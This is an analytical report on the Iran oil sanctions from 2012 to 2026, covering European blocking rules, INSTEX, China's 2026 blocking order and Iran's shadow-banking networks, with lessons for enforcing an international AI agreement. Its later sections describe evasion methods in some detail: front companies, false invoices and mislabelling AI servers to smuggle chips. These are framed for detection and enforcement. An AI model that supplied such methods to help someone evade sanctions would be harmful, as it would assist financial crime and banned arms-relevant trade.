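The 2015 nuclear deal limited Iran's nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions. When the relief began in January 2016, most oil buyers came back and Iran's oil exports quickly returned to about 2.5 million barrels a day. On May 8, 2018, President Trump announced that the United States was leaving the deal and gave foreign companies until November 4 to wind down their oil business with Iran.

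Many buyers cut back before the deadline. Iran's exports of crude and condensate, a very light oil, rose to 2.7 million barrels a day in June, more than 300,000 above the average for early 2018, but fell to 1.9 million by September, according to EIA's *Iran has produced and exported less crude oil since sanctions announcement* (2018). France and South Korea stopped importing in July, four months before the deadline.

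On November 5 the Trump administration granted exceptions to China, India, Italy, Greece, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and Turkey. Italy, Greece and Taiwan stopped buying Iranian oil late that year anyway. Their refiners may have found that banks and shippers no longer wanted the business, or may not have trusted a six-month exception. Iran's oil exports had fallen to about 1.1 million barrels a day by the end of March 2019. On April 22 the State Department announced that all the exceptions would end on May 2. *US Decision Not to Renew Iran Oil Waivers Could Have Cascading Effects*, by the law firm Steptoe, warned that ending them could also damage trade in other goods, because some of that trade relied on the same banking arrangements.

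Turkey's leaders criticised the decision and suggested that they might keep buying, but by early 2022 there were no reports that Turkey had done so. India's reported purchases also ended, after reaching as much as 800,000 barrels a day in July 2018. China publicly refused to comply and kept buying, and in July 2019 the United States sanctioned Zhuhai Zhenrong, a small Chinese company, for doing so.

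EIA's *Report on Iranian Petroleum and Petroleum Products Exports* (2025) gives yearly estimates, in thousands of barrels a day:

| Destination | 2018 | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 597 | 303 | 311 | 706 | 834 | 1,189 | 1,444 |
| Everywhere else | 1,417 | 401 | 59 | 140 | 158 | 138 | 40 |
| Total | 2,014 | 704 | 370 | 846 | 992 | 1,327 | 1,483 |

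The estimates come from tracking tankers, whose crews often try to avoid detection. From 2020, they count oil bound for Malaysia, Singapore, Vietnam and unknown ports as going to China, so China's share may be somewhat too high. The pandemic also reduced demand for oil in 2020. Even so, sales outside China fell by 97% and stayed low, while China's purchases more than doubled. China was still the main destination in 2026, according to bne IntelliNews' *Iranian oil continued reaching customers despite sanctions, EIA data shows* (2026).

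The Congressional Research Service (2025) suggests that Chinese buyers think the profit is worth the risk. Press reports describe most of them as small independent refineries, which probably have little American business to protect. In September 2023 Iranian oil reportedly sold for $13 to $20 a barrel less than Brent, the usual benchmark. A refinery that bought 50,000 barrels a day at a $13 discount would save about $237 million a year. EPRINC's *Iranian Petroleum Exports Under Shifting U.S. Sanctions Regimes* puts the discount at $2 to $4, but at $3 the refinery would still save about $55 million a year.

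In April 2024, Congress tried to raise the risk for Chinese banks that paid for Iranian oil. It declared any such payment "significant", whatever its size, and told the president to determine each year whether a Chinese bank had made one.

### Why European companies left

European governments wanted their companies to stay in Iran because trade was what they could offer Iran for keeping to the nuclear deal. France's finance minister objected that the United States was not the "economic policeman of the planet". In August 2018 the EU extended its blocking statute, a 1996 law, to cover the returning American sanctions. The statute forbids European companies to comply with the American laws it lists unless the European Commission gives them permission. It also makes American judgments under those laws unenforceable in the EU and lets companies sue to recover their losses.

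The United States could therefore punish a European company for staying in Iran, and the company's own government could punish it for leaving because of the sanctions. The American penalty could be much larger. In Germany, the maximum fine for breaking the statute was €500,000. Suppose a German company made €20 million from Iran and had €5 billion of American business at stake. By the formula used earlier, it should leave Iran if the chance of losing the American business was above 0.4%. If it was certain to pay the maximum German fine for leaving, that threshold would rise only to 0.41%.

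The fine was also easy to avoid. The statute did not oblige anyone to trade with Iran, so a company could leave and say that the business was no longer profitable. The EU's Court of Justice made this a little harder in December 2021, in a case about Telekom Deutschland, which had cut off phone and internet services to the Hamburg branch of Iran's Bank Melli. Telekom's parent group earned about half its revenue in the United States. The court ruled that a company may end a contract without giving a reason, but that if the evidence suggests it was obeying American sanctions, it must prove that it had another motive. National courts also had to consider whether making a company keep the contract would cost it too much. Most large European companies had left Iran about three years before the ruling.

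The French oil company Total had one of the largest projects, in Iran's South Pars gas field. In May 2018 it announced that it would leave unless the United States granted it a waiver. American banks took part in more than 90% of its financing, American investors held more than 30% of its shares, and it had more than $10 billion of assets in the United States. It had spent less than €40 million on the Iranian project, and no realistic European fine for leaving could have changed its decision.

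Smaller companies with no American business might have stayed, but they needed a bank to handle their payments. The European Commission tried to help by making Iran eligible for loans from the European Investment Bank, which belongs to the EU's member states. In July 2018 the bank's president declined to lend in Iran because the bank raised money from American investors. The EU had little chance of persuading private banks, over which it had less influence.

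### INSTEX

In January 2019 France, Germany and Britain set up a company called INSTEX to let Europe and Iran keep trading without sending payments to each other. If a German firm sold medicine to Iran and an Italian firm bought Iranian pistachios, the Italian firm would pay the German one, and the Iranian buyer of the medicine would pay the Iranian seller of the pistachios. Neither payment would require dollars. The Congressional Research Service's *Iran Sanctions* (2019) described INSTEX as a way for Europe to increase trade with Iran by getting around secondary sanctions.

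INSTEX completed only one transaction, a March 2020 export of medical goods reportedly worth about €500,000. Its shareholders, by then ten European states, decided to close it in March 2023. They blamed Iran for blocking further deals, while Iranian officials had long accused Europe of lacking the will to make it work.

A more basic weakness was that INSTEX could only match European exports with European imports, and Europe bought little from Iran once it stopped buying oil. Including oil would have solved that problem but risked the American penalties that companies were trying to avoid. INSTEX therefore concentrated on food and medicine, which American law already largely exempted. Even for these goods, exporters needed their banks to accept money connected with Iran.

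### How the two campaigns differed

| | 2012 | 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Allied support | EU oil embargo, insurance ban and SWIFT exclusion | European governments opposed; Saudi Arabia and the UAE promised more oil |
| Exceptions | 20 countries, renewable if they kept cutting | 8 countries, all ended after six months |
| Spare oil | Tight market, but other producers filled the gap | Surplus capacity in OPEC, the oil producers' group |
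| Speed | Down by about 60% within seven months | Down by about 60% in under 11 months |
| Durability | Exports stayed low until sanctions relief | Exports fell further, then largely recovered through China |

The 2018 campaign eventually cut Iran's exports more deeply than the 2012 campaign, even though European governments opposed it. Clayton and colleagues estimate that the United States has much less financial power alone than with its allies, but European companies behaved in 2018 almost as if their governments had joined the sanctions. A planner can probably count on large companies from friendly countries to comply even when their governments disagree. Without Europe, the United States lost the insurance ban, which had reached Asian buyers without any threat to their banks, and this made the campaign somewhat slower.

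The durability of the two campaigns is harder to compare. Iran's customers faced demands for further cuts for only about two years in the first campaign, because an interim nuclear agreement let them hold their purchases steady from January 2014. China might have increased its purchases in that campaign too if it had lasted as long as the second.

### Would it work for AI?

Oil buyers could switch suppliers because Saudi Arabia, Kuwait, Iraq, Nigeria and Angola all sold crude similar enough to Iran's for most refineries. Chip sellers and data-centre owners are in a similar position when they can easily replace the violator, as in the Malaysian example.

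A company or government that relies on the violator's AI services may be unable to replace them. The agreement itself could cause this problem if its members have capped their own models and the violator has built a much better one, because no member could then offer a replacement without breaking the cap too. The exporting states could at least promise more computing power for permitted uses, much as Saudi Arabia promised more oil.

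Exceptions for gradual cuts would suit AI services better than chips. Iran had to keep selling oil to keep earning, so each cut reduced its income. But chips accumulate, so a violator's stock could keep growing even as sales to it fell. If suppliers in one country sold a violator 100,000 chips every six months and earned exceptions by cutting sales by 20% each time, the violator would still receive about 236,000 more chips over the next two years. Planners should demand an immediate stop to hardware sales and save the exceptions for things that third parties need time to replace.

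Advance notice also gives buyers time to stock up. Iran's exports peaked in the month after Trump announced the sanctions, and Chinese buyers stockpiled 20 million barrels at the port of Dalian before the exceptions ended. A six-month wind-down for chip sales would give a violator time to do the same with chips.

The restricted accounts are easier to copy. A violator that sells AI services abroad could leave its earnings in its customers' countries and spend them there on permitted goods. The 2012 law also directed the president to persuade oil buyers to limit Iran to ordinary consumer goods and to refuse it military and dual-use technology. An AI version would have to ban sales of chips, servers and chipmaking equipment to the violator, especially if the customer's country makes them.

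A single holdout would undermine sanctions more easily in the AI case. China had to buy more than a million barrels a day to restore most of Iran's exports, and that took years. A violator that needed 10,000 chips for a forbidden cluster could buy them from one supplier in a few shipments and pay through one bank that, like Kunlun, had already lost its dollar accounts.

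## When a major power forbids compliance: China and the Iran sanctions of 2025 and 2026

On May 2, 2026, China's Commerce Ministry ordered companies in China not to obey American sanctions on five oil refineries. European governments had tried something similar in 2018, but their companies left Iran anyway. China's order is a harder test for the United States because the Chinese state controls the country's largest banks and China was already buying most of Iran's oil.

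### How the dispute grew

In March 2025, OFAC began blacklisting "teapots", the independent Chinese refineries that buy most of Iran's crude. It had listed four by the end of the year, but the trade continued. According to the U.S. Treasury's *Economic Fury Targets Global Network Fueling Iran’s Oil Trade and Shadow Fleet*, one tanker, the Seeker 8, carried more than four million barrels of Iranian oil in January and February 2026 and unloaded it in China.

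War between the United States and Iran broke out that February, and oil prices rose. The Treasury issued a one-time waiver for Iranian oil already at sea to hold prices down, the Associated Press (2026) reported. On April 15 Treasury Secretary Bessent announced that the department had also sent letters to two Chinese banks, which he did not name. The letters threatened secondary sanctions "if we can prove" that Iranian money was flowing through the banks' accounts, according to Bloomberg's *Bessent Says Chinese Banks Warned About Iran Sanctions Risk* (2026).

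On April 24 OFAC blacklisted a fifth refinery, owned by Hengli Petrochemical in Dalian. It can process about 400,000 barrels a day, far more than a typical teapot. The Treasury alleged that Hengli had bought billions of dollars' worth of Iranian oil, some of it from the sales arm of Iran's armed forces. Hengli denied ever trading with Iran and said its suppliers had guaranteed that their crude was free of sanctions. Four days later OFAC warned banks about all teapots in *Sanctions Risk of Dealing with Teapot Oil Refineries* (2026), which put China's share of Iran's oil exports at around 90%. OFAC suggested that banks explain their expectations to their Chinese correspondents.

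China had strengthened its rules against foreign sanctions before the Hengli listing. It had never issued an order under its 2021 blocking rules, but the State Council, China's cabinet, added two stronger regulations on April 7 and April 13, 2026, according to Caixin's *Five Things to Know About China’s Expanding Sanctions Shield* (2026). One lets the government punish people who collect information on Chinese supply chains in breach of Chinese law. The other, Order 835, covers almost any foreign measure that Beijing considers an improper use of power outside a state's own territory. Morrison Foerster's *Developments of China’s Counter-Sanctions Regime in 2026* (2026) notes that Order 835 also creates a blacklist of "malicious" foreign entities and allows surprise inspections.

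For the refineries, however, Beijing chose the older and milder 2021 rules. Trivium China's *China invokes Blocking Rules for first time to combat US sanctions* (2026) interpreted this choice as leaving room to escalate. Two weeks after that choice, the government used Order 835 against a European Union investigation of Nuctech, a Chinese maker of security scanners.

### What the order requires

The order forbids recognising, enforcing or observing the American sanctions on the five refineries. Debevoise's *China Triggers Its Counter-Sanctions and Anti-Extraterritorial Jurisdiction Regulations* (2026) explains that the order binds Chinese people and companies, the Chinese subsidiaries of foreign companies, and foreigners in China. The ministry can punish violators with warnings, orders to correct their conduct, and fines. The rules set no maximum fine, unlike Germany's rules for enforcing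 the EU blocking statute.

Lawyers disagree about how the order affects companies outside China. Debevoise treats them mainly as possible defendants in Chinese lawsuits. Stephenson Harwood's *China's first use of Blocking Rules against U.S. sanctions on Chinese refineries* (2026) argues that the order could cover a Singaporean bank that turned down a letter of credit for Hengli. Either way, a Chinese court could enforce a judgment only against assets within its reach, so the risk depends on how much business the bank has in China.

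The order is also narrow. It protects five refineries but not the tankers and port terminals that OFAC has blacklisted for handling the same oil. Stephenson Harwood believes it does not affect primary sanctions, so a New York bank must still block Hengli's dollars. A Chinese lawyer's commentary, CTILS's *Ministry of Commerce Issues Blocking Order Against U.S. SDN Sanctions* (2026), says that ending a contract that has become impossible to carry out in practice normally does not break the order, but refusing business that could have gone ahead does.

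A refinery that loses money because a bank obeyed the sanctions can sue for damages. A dispute that began before the order is the best guide to the sums involved. In July 2023 Haiyue, a Chinese state-controlled energy company, sent about $40 million through two American banks to an oil trader in Hong Kong. The money never arrived, and OFAC later blacklisted the trader as a front for Iran's Revolutionary Guard. In February and March 2026 Haiyue sued the banks' Chinese subsidiaries in Beijing and Shanghai for the money plus interest. Both courts accepted the cases, which were still pending when Morrison Foerster described them.

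A bank caught between the two laws has several options, none of them safe:

- It can ask the Commerce Ministry for an exemption, explaining why it needs one and for which dealings. The ministry should decide within 30 days of accepting the request.
- It can ask OFAC for a licence. A European company sued in China over a suspended payment did this in 2024, and the dispute ended once OFAC let it pay.
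- It can serve the refinery in yuan and keep the payments away from New York. This avoids primary sanctions but not secondary ones.
- It can turn down new business on commercial grounds and never mention sanctions. Banks refuse loans all the time, so a refinery would struggle to prove the real reason.
- It can leave the business to a bank with no dollar accounts to lose, as China's largest banks did when Bank of Kunlun handled payments for Iranian oil.

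### How banks and companies behaved

On May 6, four days after the order, news emerged that China's banking regulator had advised the largest banks to stop making new loans to the same five refineries. Bloomberg's *China Asks Banks to Pause New Loans to US-Sanctioned Refiner* (2026) cited unnamed people familiar with the matter. According to The Standard's *China asks banks to pause new loans to US sanctioned refiners* (2026), the regulator verbally advised banks against new yuan loans but told them not to call in existing credit. The article added that Reuters could not immediately confirm the report.

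If the report is right, one part of the Chinese state forbade banks to comply with the sanctions while another told them to limit their exposure. Fear of American penalties is a likely motive, especially as the banks were also told to review their dealings with the refineries. But a lender might hesitate simply because a company that has just lost access to dollars is a worse credit risk. The pause doesn't show that banks stopped handling the refineries' payments.

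The sanctions hurt Hengli despite the order. Its share price fell by as much as 10%. The group cut the blacklisted refinery's stake in its Singapore trading company from 100% to 5% and gave the rest to Chinese local government entities, according to Geopolitechs' *China Uses Blocking Law for First Time to Counter U.S. Sanctions* (2026). That put the refinery's stake well below OFAC's 50% ownership threshold, which was probably the aim. Some traders doubted that the change would reassure anyone.

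Howe and Chen (2026) reported that Hengli also redirected its petrochemical sales to the domestic market and that traders expected it to rely more on sanctioned crude. Another Chinese refiner, Yulong, had bought more Russian oil after Britain and the EU sanctioned it for dealing in that oil. Blacklisting a buyer can therefore push it further into the forbidden trade, because legitimate suppliers stop selling to it and it has less to lose from further violations.

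There is less evidence on multinationals. Many had probably dropped the first four refineries during 2025, when no Chinese order forbade it. Caixin reported that Chinese lawyers expected cautious enforcement, and neither Debevoise nor Morrison Foerster describes a fine or a lawsuit under the May order itself. Foreign banks may have judged that quiet compliance with Washington was still safer.

President Trump also wavered. After meeting Xi Jinping in Beijing in mid-May, he said he might lift the sanctions on the Chinese oil companies and would decide within days (Bloomberg's *Trump Says He May Remove Some Iran-Linked Sanctions on China* (2026)). A week later he had not lifted them, but a Chinese bank deciding whether to drop a refinery now had to consider that the sanctions might soon be lifted.

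### Operation Economic Outcast

On August 24 Bessent launched a broader campaign, Operation Economic Outcast, to cut Iran off from its remaining trading partners. OFAC newly exposed five sectors of Iran's economy to sanctions, including technology and digital assets, so a company that supplies servers to an Iranian data centre now risks blacklisting even if it has no link to Iran's military.

Treasury, State Department and military officials visited foreign governments with lists of activities to shut down. Bessent said, for example, that every branch of Iran's Bank Melli must close. Four days later, OFAC blacklisted the manager of the bank's Dubai branch. OFAC also warned shipping companies not to accept insurance from the Iranian bodies controlling passage through the Strait of Hormuz, or even answer their requests for information. Debevoise points out that the campaign also affected ordinary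 Iranians, because OFAC suspended permits for family remittances and academic exchanges.

Compliance was clearest in Egypt and the Emirates, where Banque Misr agreed to give up its branches after FinCEN threatened their dollar accounts. It was patchier elsewhere, and three months of pressure had evidently not closed the channels that Iran used for foreign trade. On November 23 the Treasury blacklisted two dozen exchange houses and front companies that it said had kept that trade running, some of them in the Emirates, Turkey and Hong Kong (Shalal (2026), in *US imposes sanctions on dozens linked to Iran's shadow banking networks*).

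China publicly refused, saying through its foreign ministry that cooperation with Iran "should not be disrupted or undermined" and promising to protect Chinese interests. The United States had avoided sanctioning any major Chinese bank or company connected to the American financial system, according to ABC News' *Trump's new economic squeeze on Iran has a big challenge* (2026). The August listings did include smaller targets in mainland China and Hong Kong.

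Politics was one reason for sparing the large banks, and their size was probably another. Xi was due in Washington in September, and both governments wanted to preserve their trade truce. Edgard Kagan, a former American ambassador to Malaysia, told the Associated Press that the announcement carefully avoided specifics about China that might have disrupted the summit.

### What happened to the oil

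Iran's oil sales to China fell in 2026, but sanctions may have had little to do with it. AsiaOne's *Iran oil stuck at sea surges* (2026) reports that Iran exported more in July, during an interim peace deal, but China's independent "teapot" refiners bought cheaper crude from Iraq, Qatar and the Emirates. Unsold Iranian cargoes built up at sea. The deal then collapsed, and on July 13 the United States reimposed a naval blockade of Iran's ports. By late August, Chinese buyers were receiving fewer offers of Iranian crude and prices had jumped (Liu and Chen, *Iranian oil offers to Chinese buyers fall as US blockade bites*, 2026).

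Gnana (2026), in *China’s Iranian oil imports nearly halve since war*, put the fall at almost 50%. If China's prewar purchases were close to the 2024 average of 1.44 million barrels a day, that would leave roughly 750,000. But *Iran’s oil sales to China hold steady despite US economic war* (2026), from Iran's state broadcaster PressTV, described sales as largely steady over the year. The lower figure seems more credible, because it fits what traders told Liu and Chen and Iran has an interest in looking unharmed.

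By November, total Gulf oil exports had recovered to 18.4 million barrels a day, compared with a pre-war average of 22.3 million, according to Kommersant's *Экспорт нефти из стран Персидского залива в ноябре достиг 80%* (2026). This total includes Iran's neighbours, so we can't tell from it how much Iran was selling.

The blockade, wartime damage and cheaper rival crude coincided with the new sanctions, so nobody can say how much of the fall the sanctions caused. The more useful evidence comes from the year before the war, when OFAC blacklisted four refineries and China kept taking most of Iran's exports.

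### Does the threat work without being used?

One view is that a threat fails when the sanctioning state is afraid to carry it out. Analysts quoted in CBS News' *If the U.S. wants to end the war with Iran* (2026) expected Iran to survive the August campaign unless the United States imposed meaningful sanctions on China. Sanctions experts told Raufoglu, in *What If China Doesn't Play Ball?*, that the campaign could work only if the United States acted on its threats. By late August, Washington had sent two warning letters but had not sanctioned a major Chinese bank.

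The opposing view is that China's largest banks avoid Iranian business anyway, so the threat works without being carried out. The reported loan pause supports this, as does the banks' decision in 2024 to stop accepting yuan payments from Russian companies after a similar American threat. Stephenson Harwood also expects international banks to lean towards following American rules, because so many of their payments involve the United States.

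The formula used earlier shows why large banks might stay away even if they think sanctions are unlikely. The large bank in that example had $20 billion at stake and made $100 million of profit from the violator, so it should stop dealing with the violator once the chance of being cut off passes 0.5%. Suppose China's order also made the bank certain to lose a $40 million lawsuit for leaving, about the size of Haiyue's claim. The threshold would rise only to 0.7%, so the threat of sanctions could still deter the bank even if Washington were very reluctant to act.

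A state-owned bank can face government orders as well as lawsuits, because Beijing appoints its managers and could tell them to serve the refineries. The loan pause suggests that Beijing preferred not to do so in May. Kagan describes the Chinese approach as complying as little as possible without openly confronting the United States.

The evidence supports the second view for large banks, though not conclusively. Much of it comes from one report with anonymous sources, and the Treasury's letters imply that it suspected two Chinese banks, of unknown size, of handling Iranian money. But if the first view were right about large banks, they should have returned to Iranian business as American restraint became obvious, and there is little public sign that they did.

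The first view is closer to the truth for the oil trade as a whole. Iran doesn't need China's largest banks. The teapots depend less on dollars than the state refiners do, and banks can settle their purchases in yuan, which is harder for American authorities to see (Fortune, 2026). Hengli says it pays for crude in yuan and has no American assets, according to Caixin (2026), although OFAC says that teapots have also used dollars and bought American technology. The threat kept the most vulnerable banks out of the oil trade, but the trade could continue without them.

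### If a great power breaks an AI agreement

A violator's government can pay for a forbidden AI project in its own currency through a bank with no dollar business. If China were the violator, sanctioning one of its large banks would do a lot of damage but might not stop the project. Foreign suppliers of chips and computing time would be better targets, since many need dollars and are outside China's direct control.

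But China could threaten them too. The Malaysian data-centre owner in the earlier example would lose $400 million if sanctioned and gain $35 million by keeping the violator as a customer, so it should evict the violator once the chance of American sanctions passed about 9%. If China threatened to cut off $100 million of the owner's other business in response to an eviction, and the owner thought there was a 50% chance that China would do it, the threshold would rise to about 21%. The United States could respond by making sanctions more likely or by offering to replace the lost business.

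China's new supply-chain regulation could cause trouble even earlier. Under American rules, chip sellers and cloud providers are supposed to find out who really owns and uses their customers' equipment. A company that made those enquiries inside China might now break Chinese law.

When a great power shelters a company instead of running the project itself, sanctions can drive away the company's foreign customers and make its domestic banks more careful about lending, as the Hengli case shows. The sanctions did real harm to Hengli, but it could keep operating at home. An AI company with enough chips and a protective government could likewise finish its training run.

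Geopolitechs notes that China's blocking rules generally do not apply when China is carrying out treaty obligations, such as sanctions ordered by the UN Security Council. If China joined an AI agreement that required members to impose sanctions after a finding of violation, it would have much less legal room to forbid its banks to comply. The council in the MIRI draft can only "call for" sanctions, so China's Commerce Ministry could argue that they were not mandatory. An agreement should make sanctions mandatory and bar members from using blocking rules against them.

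Before making a threat, a planner also needs to know whether the president would carry it out during a trade truce or just before a summit. In 2026 Bessent ran the sanctions on Iran while negotiating with China over trade and AI incidents. A president might accept a bigger fight to stop superintelligence than to reduce Iran's oil income, but Chinese banks would still remember which threats Washington had carried out. A threat against a smaller Chinese bank, or against one foreign branch of a large one, would be easier to believe.

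## Finding payments hidden by front companies and exchange houses

Few foreign banks will knowingly open an account for a sanctioned Iranian bank, so Iran's banks pay and collect money through companies that appear to have nothing to do with Iran. The US Treasury calls this network "shadow banking". It weakens secondary sanctions because a foreign bank that doesn't know it is serving an Iranian bank has no reason to stop.

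### Who holds the money

Under the central bank's supervision, sanctioned Iranian banks rely on three kinds of company:

- Rahbar companies (*rahbar* is Persian for "leader") belong to a particular bank and manage its hidden payments abroad.
- Exchange houses are currency dealers in Iran that usually serve several banks at once.
- Front companies, mostly in Dubai and Hong Kong, hold the foreign bank accounts. Newsroom America's *Treasury Sanctions Two Dozen Iranian Exchange Houses and Front Companies* (2026) puts their number in the thousands.

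Exchange houses are often family partnerships whose partners are personally liable for the banks' money, according to the U.S. Treasury's *Treasury Targets Key Supreme Leader Financier and Iran's Shadow Exchange Houses*. OFAC blacklisted three exchange houses in that action, and two of them had contracts with eight banks each, so finding one exchange house can disrupt payments for many banks.

In Shahr Bank's network, for example, the bank's rahbar company in Iran worked with Alps International, an exchange house front in Dubai. Alps chose a shell company, which exists only on paper, to receive each payment. It then wrote an invoice on the shell's letterhead and arranged the transfer through the shell's bank account. U.S. Treasury's *Treasury Dismantles Iranian Regime's Global Clandestine Currency Networks* (2026) estimates that Alps handled hundreds of millions of dollars this way in 2026.

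Much of this money never needs to enter Iran. Suppose a Chinese refinery owes an Iranian oil exporter $10 million, and an Iranian factory owes a Turkish firm $9 million for machinery. The refinery pays $10 million to a Hong Kong front company, which pays the Turkish firm $9 million. In Tehran, the factory pays the exporter $9 million worth of rials. The remaining $1 million stays in Hong Kong for the next purchase.

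INSTEX worked in a similar way on a tiny scale. Iran has its own state-backed centre, which pairs exporters with importers for tens of billions of dollars of trade a year, according to the Treasury. OFAC blacklisted the centre in November 2026.

### What American banks saw in 2024

The most detailed public count comes from FinCEN's *Iranian Shadow Banking*, published in October 2025. FinCEN began with American banks' reports of suspicious payments made during 2024 and added some records of foreign institutions' correspondent transactions. It kept only payments of at least $500,000 whose link to Iran it could corroborate. That left 2,027 transactions worth about $9 billion, an average of $4.4 million each. 166 companies accounted for 95% of the activity.

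| Type of company | Amount sent or received | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Likely shell companies | $5 billion | 56% |
| Oil companies | $4 billion | 44% |
| Shipping companies | $707 million | 8% |
| Investment companies | $665 million | 7% |
| Technology buyers | $413 million | 5% |

The shares add up to more than 100% because a payment from an oil company to a shell counts under both.

| Companies based in | Sent | Received |
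|---|---|---|
| Hong Kong | $4.4 billion | $1.3 billion |
| UAE, almost all in Dubai | $1.9 billion | $5.6 billion |
| Singapore | $1.8 billion | $0.6 billion |

Hong Kong companies sent over three times as much as they received. Iran sells most of its oil for yuan, according to the U.S. Treasury's *Economic Fury Targets Iranian Shadow Banking Networks Moving Billions in Foreign Currency*. The missing receipts were therefore probably yuan payments, which American banks don't handle. The Dubai companies received more than they sent, perhaps because they spent much of the money in dirhams. American banks seem to have seen mainly the middle of the route, where the money was in dollars.

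The $9 billion could understate or overstate evasion. It leaves out payments that nobody flagged and almost everything in other currencies. But bank reports can include legal business and attempted payments that never went through, and the same oil money may count again each time it moves between front companies. Some of the companies involved may not have known they were dealing with Iran. One Singapore oil company sent about $500 million from an account at an American institution to a UAE company that OFAC later blacklisted.

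### Does a bigger number mean more evasion?

In November 2026 FinCEN published an update covering January 2025 to August 2026. It identified $14.7 billion, a larger total than before, but over 20 months instead of 12. The monthly average fell slightly, from $750 million to $735 million, assuming FinCEN counted the same way both times.

Even the monthly figure depends on how well banks detect these payments. In June 2025 FinCEN (2025) gave banks a new list of warning signs and a keyword for reports on Iran, which probably led them to report more. Suppose Iran moved $2 billion a month through American banks in 2024 and the banks caught 37.5% of it. FinCEN would have counted $750 million a month. If the true flow then fell by a quarter, to $1.5 billion, while detection rose to 49%, FinCEN would have counted $735 million, almost the same as before.

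Christenson (2026), in *Treasury uncovers nearly $15B in possible Iranian shadow banking networks*, reported that $11.3 billion of the nearly $15 billion involved companies in the UAE. That share, 77%, was up from 71% in 2024, so repeated blacklistings had not driven the trade out of Dubai. FinCEN also found that Iran's methods had stayed much the same, according to Newsroom America's *Treasury's FinCEN Flags Nearly $15 Billion in Potential Iranian Shadow Banking* (2026).

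The biggest route, from banks in mainland China to banks in the UAE, carried $2.6 billion in the 20 months. It seems to have shrunk, because shell companies sent about $3 billion to the UAE in 2024 alone, mostly from accounts at Chinese banks. Either less money was moving or American banks could see less of it.

### False invoices

A front company needs to give its bank an innocent reason for each payment. Suppose a Hong Kong front wants to move money to Dubai. A Dubai front ships it 1,000 pumps worth $2,000 each and charges $10,000 each. The Hong Kong front pays the $10 million bill, and its bank sees an invoice, a shipping document and a payment that all match. The pumps are worth only $2 million, so the other $8 million has moved to Dubai disguised as trade.

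This is called trade-based money laundering. Investigators can catch it by comparing the price with what other importers pay for similar pumps, but banks seldom have that data. Some launderers ship no pumps and forge the shipping papers too.

A chip smuggler would more likely understate the price. A seller could ship 40 AI servers worth $10 million, label them as used office computers and invoice the buyer for $2 million. The buyer would pay the other $8 million through an unrelated company. A bank looking for large payments to server sellers would miss the sale, but a customs officer who opened a crate would find the servers.

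### Oil for construction, and gold

Barter can avoid foreign banks altogether. In October 2025 The Wall Street Journal reported that China was paying for some Iranian oil with construction work in Iran. A Chinese buyer deposited the money for the oil with a little-known financing company called Chuxin, which paid Chinese contractors working on Iranian projects. Sinosure, a Chinese state insurer, covered the projects. The newspaper put these payments at up to $8.4 billion in 2024, almost as much as the dollar payments FinCEN found that year. FinCEN's method would not detect any of them.

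An investigator would have to start from the building sites, contractors and insurance policies. This arrangement also limits Iran, which can spend the money only on what Chinese contractors will build. A violator of an AI agreement could obtain the shell of a data centre and its power supply this way, but it would still need someone willing to provide the chips.

In 2012 Turkey was buying Iranian natural gas, but sanctions made it hard to pay Iran in dollars or euros, so Turkey paid in lira at Halkbank. Iran used the lira to buy gold, which it could spend more freely, and couriers took the gold to Iran, often by way of Dubai. Turkey's gold exports to Iran rose from about $54 million in 2011 to $6.5 billion in 2012, or roughly 120 tonnes at that year's prices.

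Gold sales to Iran appeared in Turkey's trade statistics, so nobody needed secret bank records to spot them. They were legally difficult to stop because President Obama's July 2012 order covered sales to Iran's government but not to private buyers, and a broader ban passed by Congress took effect only in July 2013. An order on AI should therefore forbid supplying chips, whatever the buyer offers in return.

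### From a warning sign to a blacklisting

An investigator looking for a hidden network can work through four steps.

1. **Look for companies that don't make sense.** Typical fronts are new, have little or no website, and move large sums for no clear reason. They may share an address or trading partners with a company already on the blacklist. For oil, ship-tracking records may contradict the papers that the customer gave its bank. Any of these can be innocent, so several together are much stronger evidence.
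2. **Find the real owners.** Nationality is a poor guide. The owners of Opal Exchange, an Iranian exchange house, registered front companies as citizens of Dominica, a Caribbean state that sells citizenship. Matching names, birth dates and phone numbers across company registers should work better.
3. **Follow the money to the manager.** One front company may serve several exchange houses. Khandan Exchange, for example, used both a Hong Kong front that other houses shared and Naba Alzaki, one of the Banque Misr customers that FinCEN named. Shared fronts let an investigator connect networks that look separate.
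4. **List the network together.** On May 1, 2026, OFAC blacklisted Opal Exchange, its owners and 13 of its fronts on the same day. Listing one front at a time would have warned the others to move their money.

Replacement front companies can appear quickly because Hong Kong can register a company online within about an hour, though opening a bank account usually takes much longer. One recently incorporated Hong Kong company in FinCEN's data sent about $80 million to five likely shells in the UAE between August and December 2024. Refusing bank accounts to new companies with no visible business probably slows the network more than blacklisting old names.

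Enforcement usually takes longer. In April 2026 OFAC blacklisted Shuqun, a British company that had moved over $70 million for Iranian oil in 2024, according to Times of Oman's *Economic Fury*. That was at least 15 months after the payments. A violator of an AI agreement could receive the chips it paid for long before OFAC blacklisted the company that moved the money.

By August 2026, OFAC had acted against Iran's hidden banking network eight times that year, and Treasury Secretary Bessent claimed that Iran was "running out of ways to move money". OFAC found two dozen more targets in November.

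### What hiding costs Iran

Iran has to sell its oil at a discount and then pay people to move the proceeds. The rough estimate below uses 2024 figures to exclude the effects of the 2026 naval blockade. Iran exported about 1.48 million barrels a day that year, which would have earned $43 billion at the average Brent price of about $80. Published estimates of the discount range from a few dollars to $13 a barrel or more. The fees for moving the money are mostly secret, so the 3% and 10% below are assumptions.

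With a $3 discount and 3% fees, Iran would have lost $2.9 billion, or 7% of the full value. With a $13 discount and 10% fees, it would have lost $10.7 billion, or 25%. These figures exclude the costs of extra shipping and false identities. The foreign passports that exchange house owners buy can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars each, according to the U.S. Treasury's *Economic Fury Targets Networks Generating Billions for Iran's Terrorist Regime*.

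Theft may add much more. Khandan Exchange alone held over $117 million for sanctioned banks, which could hardly sue in a Dubai court if the money disappeared. The Treasury claims that middlemen are stealing state money and increasingly failing to bring export earnings home. It has an interest in making the network look corrupt, but the middlemen do have the opportunity to steal.

If the aim is to reduce Iran's income, sanctions that cost it $10 billion a year are a partial success even though it still sells oil. Similar evasion could make sanctions a complete failure if the aim is to deny a violator AI chips. If evasion raised the price of chips by 25%, $312 million would buy 8,000 H100s instead of 10,000, and the forbidden training run would take 70 hours instead of 56. Higher prices would matter more to a violator that had to keep buying chips for years.

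### Looking for chips instead of oil

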